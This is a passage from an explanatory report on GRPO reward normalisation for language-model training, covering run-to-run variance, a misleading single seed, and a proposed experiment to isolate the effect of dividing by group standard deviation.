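where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. For pass@256 in these three runs, $s$ is about 2.3 points, so detecting a difference of 2 points would take over 20 runs of each rule. Using the same seeds for both rules can reduce this number. The paper's own method, which shifts credit toward rarer correct solutions, beat GRPO at pass@256 by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points in the three pairs of runs. These differences vary much less than the scores themselves.

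One exceptional seed can also exaggerate an effect. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compares Dr. GRPO with a sign-based advantage, which ignores how far a reward is from the group mean. On GSM8K with groups of eight, seven Dr. GRPO runs all scored between 80.9% and 82.2%. With the sign-based rule, seed 42 scored 93.6%, but the next two seeds scored 84.1% and 84.6%. Seed 42 alone would have shown a lead of 11 points instead of 2 to 4. On the harder MATH-500 problems, Dr. GRPO did better, averaging 32.3% compared with 29.3% for the sign-based rule.

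Comparisons based on a few training runs were unreliable in reinforcement learning long before it was used to train language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 analysis of Atari games by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that comparing average scores from five runs per game would make a useless change look beneficial more than half the time.

### A test that would isolate σ

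A better experiment would compare three rules that all subtract the group mean. One would then divide by group σ, one would divide by the standard deviation of the centred rewards over the batch, and one would not divide at all. All three would drop unanimous groups. The first two rules would then produce advantages of the same overall size, so comparing them would show the effect of reweighting questions. Comparing the last two would show the effect of scale. As a stricter check, the trainer could give every update the same length, as Wei and colleagues did. Each rule would also need its own learning-rate search, since one might work with longer steps than the others.

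The experiment should use two versions of the training data, one with success rates between 20% and 80% and one with many questions near 0% and 100%. If the difficulty weights matter, dividing by group σ should change the results much more on the second version. The experiment should also test both binary and graded rewards. A graded reward could include a known amount of random error and a slight preference for longer answers, so researchers could measure how much each rule amplifies them.

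Measuring only accuracy would miss some of the effects. In the gene-forecasting experiment described earlier, dividing by σ barely changed accuracy but made the forecasts badly overconfident. The test should include some questions with uncertain outcomes and measure calibration on them. It should also record pass@k and the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately, and use the same averaging rule in every run.

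Comparing three rules across two kinds of reward, two difficulty ranges and five shared seeds requires 60 runs for one model, or 120 with a second model from outside the Qwen family. An experiment of this size is feasible for small models, since Wei and colleagues trained 96 language models for their comparison with PPO.
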